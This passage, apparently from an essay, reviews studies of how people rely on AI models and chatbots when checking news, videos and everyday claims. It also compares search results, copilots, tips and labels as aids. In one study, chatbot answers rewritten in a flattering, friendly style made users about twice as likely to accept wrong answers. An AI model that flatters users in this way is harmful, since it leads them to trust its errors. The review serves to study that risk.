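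The paper suggests checking with a second AI tool, because people who did so were more accurate. But this link was clear only when the chatbot's first answer was right, so it is weak evidence that a second tool helps catch errors. Individuals also did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so the link may reflect the kind of person who checks this way.

Half of the participants got the same chatbot answers as the other half, but rewritten in a friendly style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other half, although the evidence for this is moderate (p = .030). Few participants mentioned the friendliness when explaining their decisions.

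The split between people who always check and people who never do may differ in the general population. Most invitees dropped out when they learned about the tracking extension, and those who stayed knew the researchers could see which pages they opened.

### Equally sure of right and wrong answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about news videos, such as coverage of the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some people had only the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant answered correctly in the first two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

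The table shows the share of correct answers for videos lasting one to five minutes. Some figures are calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

| | Watched the part with the answer | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Assistant giving right answers | 93% | 85% |
| Assistant giving wrong answers | 81% | 17% |

The assistant both helped and harmed people most when they used it instead of watching the video. People who had seen the relevant part were fairly well protected against its wrong answers.

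People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a reliable one or a misleading one. Someone who checks only when they feel unsure would therefore skip the check just as often when the assistant is wrong.

The assistant also changed how people worked. Without it, people watched the relevant part of the video before 75% of their answers. With it, they relied only on watching for 26% of their answers and only on the assistant for 42%. Over the three rounds, the share based on the assistant alone rose by about 15 percentage points. A minority did become suspicious when the assistant started giving wrong answers. For short videos, the share of answers that people checked against the video after asking the assistant rose from 7.9% to 15.7%.

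People chose whether to watch, so those who skipped the video may differ from those who didn't. They had also learned to trust the assistant during the two good rounds, as people do from good answers in daily life. All the videos were genuine, and the questions were about what the videos showed, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow an assistant that called a fake real.

An earlier study also found that people follow wrong AI verdicts on news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed people a ChatGPT model's fact-checks of political headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. The AI fact-checks lowered belief in true headlines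 that the model had wrongly called false, and raised belief in false headlines that it was unsure about. Models have improved greatly since then, so wrong verdicts are rarer, but this doesn't make people better at resisting them.

### Search results beside the answer

Showing evidence next to an assistant's answer seems to help people check it. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans nine AI answers each to everyday questions, such as what happens when you swallow gum. Three answers were correct, three slightly wrong (e.g. that swallowed gum often blocks the intestines) and three badly wrong (e.g. that it wraps around your organs and makes you laugh). One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search themselves. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

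| Type of answer | No search results | Three results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both supplied search results and people's own searches made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious. The gap between their ratings of correct and slightly wrong answers grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with their own searches. Only people who searched for themselves became more likely to believe the correct answers. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious of evidence an AI system supplies when it supports the system's answer, but not when it contradicts that answer.

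This outcome is better than in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, where searching raised belief in false news. The search results probably explain the difference. Here they contained a correct answer about nine times in ten, because the questions were old and well documented. A new rumour would have far fewer good pages about it.

The experiment measured the effect of checking but not how often people check, since the searching group had to upload a screenshot of their results. Companies may also be reluctant to make checking this easy, because participants with search results rated the AI model about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 among those who saw only its answers.

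### Copilots and tips that teach people to search

Some researchers have built assistants that teach people how to check claims but don't give a verdict. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested one with 261 people, each asked to find out whether a medical treatment works, such as traction for low back pain. One group used an ordinary search page. A second group's page also had an AI overview that deliberately gave the wrong answer. A third group had the same overview and a chat-based copilot, which asked questions about how to judge sources and encouraged lateral reading.

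| Search page | Correct answers | Opened at least one search result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| With a wrong AI overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| With a wrong AI overview and the copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong overview lowered accuracy by almost 23 points. People with the copilot did nine points better than those with the overview alone, but the groups were so small that the gap could easily be due to chance.

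The copilot took up the time and effort that people needed for checking. They talked to it for about three minutes on average, nearly always before searching. Fewer than half then opened any search result. Across all three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Some participants liked being made to think, but others wanted an answer, including one who told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

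The copilot's lessons also didn't address people's apparent preference for "yes" answers. Participants were right 89% of the time about melatonin for jet lag, the only one of the three treatments that works, but 42% and 33% of the time about the other two. When their first click went to a result with a clear yes or no answer, that answer was "yes" 97% of the time, although "yes" pages were only about twice as common as "no" pages.

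The same researchers then tried a lighter design to reduce the mental effort. In *Seek and You Shall Find*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) showed short tips beside the search results only at certain moments. For example, if someone hadn't opened a result within 20 seconds of searching, a tip explained why reading the whole page matters. Another tip suggested adding a phrase such as "systematic review" to the search. The researchers wrote the tips in advance, so the experiment tested the advice and its timing, not a live AI system.

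Among 170 people, those who saw the tips ran more searches than those who didn't (1.96 against 1.12) and viewed about twice as many results (2.64 against 1.30). But 73.0% of them answered correctly, compared with 73.2% of the others. The tips seemed to help with harder questions and hurt slightly with easy ones, although few people answered each question. The classroom studies of lateral reading also found that people learned to search more but didn't judge better.

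### A news tool that increased cross-checking

*I Started to Actually Develop Confidence* (Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 laboratory test of a browser tool on 100 mostly young adults. Each read six news articles, three of which the researchers had classed as false. Half the participants had the tool, which showed the source's political leaning and the article's tone. On the false articles, it also showed warnings and highlighted loaded words such as "notorious", with links to fact-checking material.

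In session recordings, the researchers counted 58 cases of people with the tool opening new tabs to check an article, compared with 30 in the other group. The increase was just as large for true articles, which had no warnings, so the extra checking was not limited to articles the tool had flagged. The tool may have supported people's checking while it was switched on.

The effect on judgment is less clear. People with the tool rated the false articles 2.68 on a five-point credibility scale, compared with 2.95 for people without it. But the warnings appeared only on articles the researchers considered false, so readers could have lowered their ratings just because they saw a warning.

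One of the "false" articles was a CBS News report that a substance found in the White House was cocaine, which laboratory tests had confirmed. The tool marked the article's mention of the White House as misleading because no official statement was attached. A lower credibility rating for that article was probably a mistake that the tool had encouraged.

The researchers call the study exploratory, and it had fewer participants than they calculated they needed. Of the 28 tool users interviewed, 5 worried that the tool had made them more sceptical of all news.

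### A short quiz compared with ready-made labels

*Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, compares tools that help people judge posts themselves with labels that mark posts as false. In March 2025, Ofcom had 6,000 adults rate 15 social media posts as true or false and say how confident they were. Five posts were false. Some participants first took a quiz in which they judged practice posts, got immediate feedback and read tips on spotting false content. Others saw labels on the false posts, such as "AI has flagged this information as fake."

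The score runs from 0 (complete confidence in wrong answers) to 100 (complete confidence in right answers). The table covers the first four rounds of the trial.

| What participants got | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.6 |
| Notes from other users | 66.5 |
| Fact-checker label | 68.0 |
| AI label | 68.7 |
| Quiz and a reminder halfway through | 69.0 |
| Quiz | 70.0 |
| Quiz and AI label | 70.7 |
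| Quiz, reminder and fact-checker label | 70.8 |

The quiz did slightly better than the labels, even though it gave no information about the posts in the test. But its lead over the AI label was only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, and adding a reminder lowered the score. Ofcom's conclusion that such tools work better than labels is plausible, but the evidence is modest.

More surprisingly, the labels helped little. They appeared on every false post and no true ones, so anyone who believed them would have identified all five false posts. Participants also earned a small bonus for each right answer. Many must have missed or distrusted the labels, so people can also rely too little on a verdict that is always right.

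The labels were always correct, so the trial can't show what people do when a label is wrong. The quiz came closer to testing whether help strengthens people's own checking, because they had to work without its feedback afterwards, though only for a few minutes.

Ofcom found no significant loss of accuracy on true posts in those rounds. A larger final test compared the best combination (quiz, reminder and fact-checker label) with no help. The combination raised the average score by 4.9 points but made people less accurate on some true posts, as training in spotting false content sometimes does.

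### Asking for sources instead of a verdict

People can get some of the benefit of these designs from an ordinary assistant by changing what they ask for. Instead of asking "Did this really happen?", a viewer of the hospital clip could write, "Find reports that this politician shouted at a nurse in the county hospital on Tuesday. For each one, give the link and say how the writer knows. Don't tell me whether it happened. List what nobody has established yet."

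The table compares what the two viewers might get back.

| When they ask | Answer to the request for a verdict | Answer to the request for sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes after the clip appears | Yes, the video appears genuine | No reports yet. It is unknown who filmed the clip and whether the hospital has commented |
| The next day | Yes, several outlets have reported it | Two reports. One only embeds the clip, and the other quotes a patient from the ward. It is still unknown who filmed the clip |

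After ten minutes, the "yes" is only a guess, but the first viewer can't tell. The viewer who asked for sources sees that there are none, so they have no reason to become more confident.

The next day, the first viewer still has only a "yes", while the second can see that one report adds almost nothing and can open the other to read what the patient said. If the link is dead or the page contains no interview, the second viewer has caught the assistant's mistake. This check depends on opening the link, since a viewer who doesn't read the sources is still relying on the assistant's word, as with a verdict.

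None of these experiments tested this prompt. The best evidence for it is that search results shown beside an answer helped participants in Nahar and colleagues' study reject wrong answers. The prompt also avoids what frustrated people about the teaching copilot, because the assistant does the searching and leaves only the judgment to the user. But an assistant can still miss a report or describe one inaccurately.

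### The case for accepting the verdict

Comparing an assistant's verdict with a careful check is often unfair, because many people would not have checked. In the lateral-reading example, a lesson that got 20% of people to search raised average accuracy only to 64%. If everyone instead accepted the verdicts of an assistant that is right 75% of the time, average accuracy would match the assistant's. Delegating would raise accuracy from 60% to 75% for someone who never checks, but lower it from 80% to 75% for someone who always does.

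The video experiment supports this argument. People who skipped the relevant part of a long video were about 85% accurate with a reliable assistant, 50% with none and 17% with a misleading one. At those rates, they would do better without the assistant only if it were wrong more than half the time.

Relying on an assistant can also remain worthwhile as people check its answers less, because a more accurate assistant can still leave them with fewer false beliefs. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 250 of 1,000 answers, and its users check half of the answers and catch every error they check. That leaves 125 errors. If a better assistant is wrong in only 50 of 1,000 answers and its users check one answer in ten, 45 errors remain.

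These averages obscure how unevenly an assistant's mistakes are spread. Mistakes are probably most common for new or local events, when people most need help, and forgers can target those events. People checking on their own also make different mistakes, so friends can correct one another. If a thousand people ask the same assistant about a clip, they may all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation.

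Delegating checks to an AI assistant therefore makes most sense for old, widely covered claims and for the many posts that a person wouldn't otherwise check. For a new clip that somebody wants to share, an assistant's "yes" is a poor substitute for opening a report about it. If there are no reports yet, the person can wait and ask the assistant again the next day.
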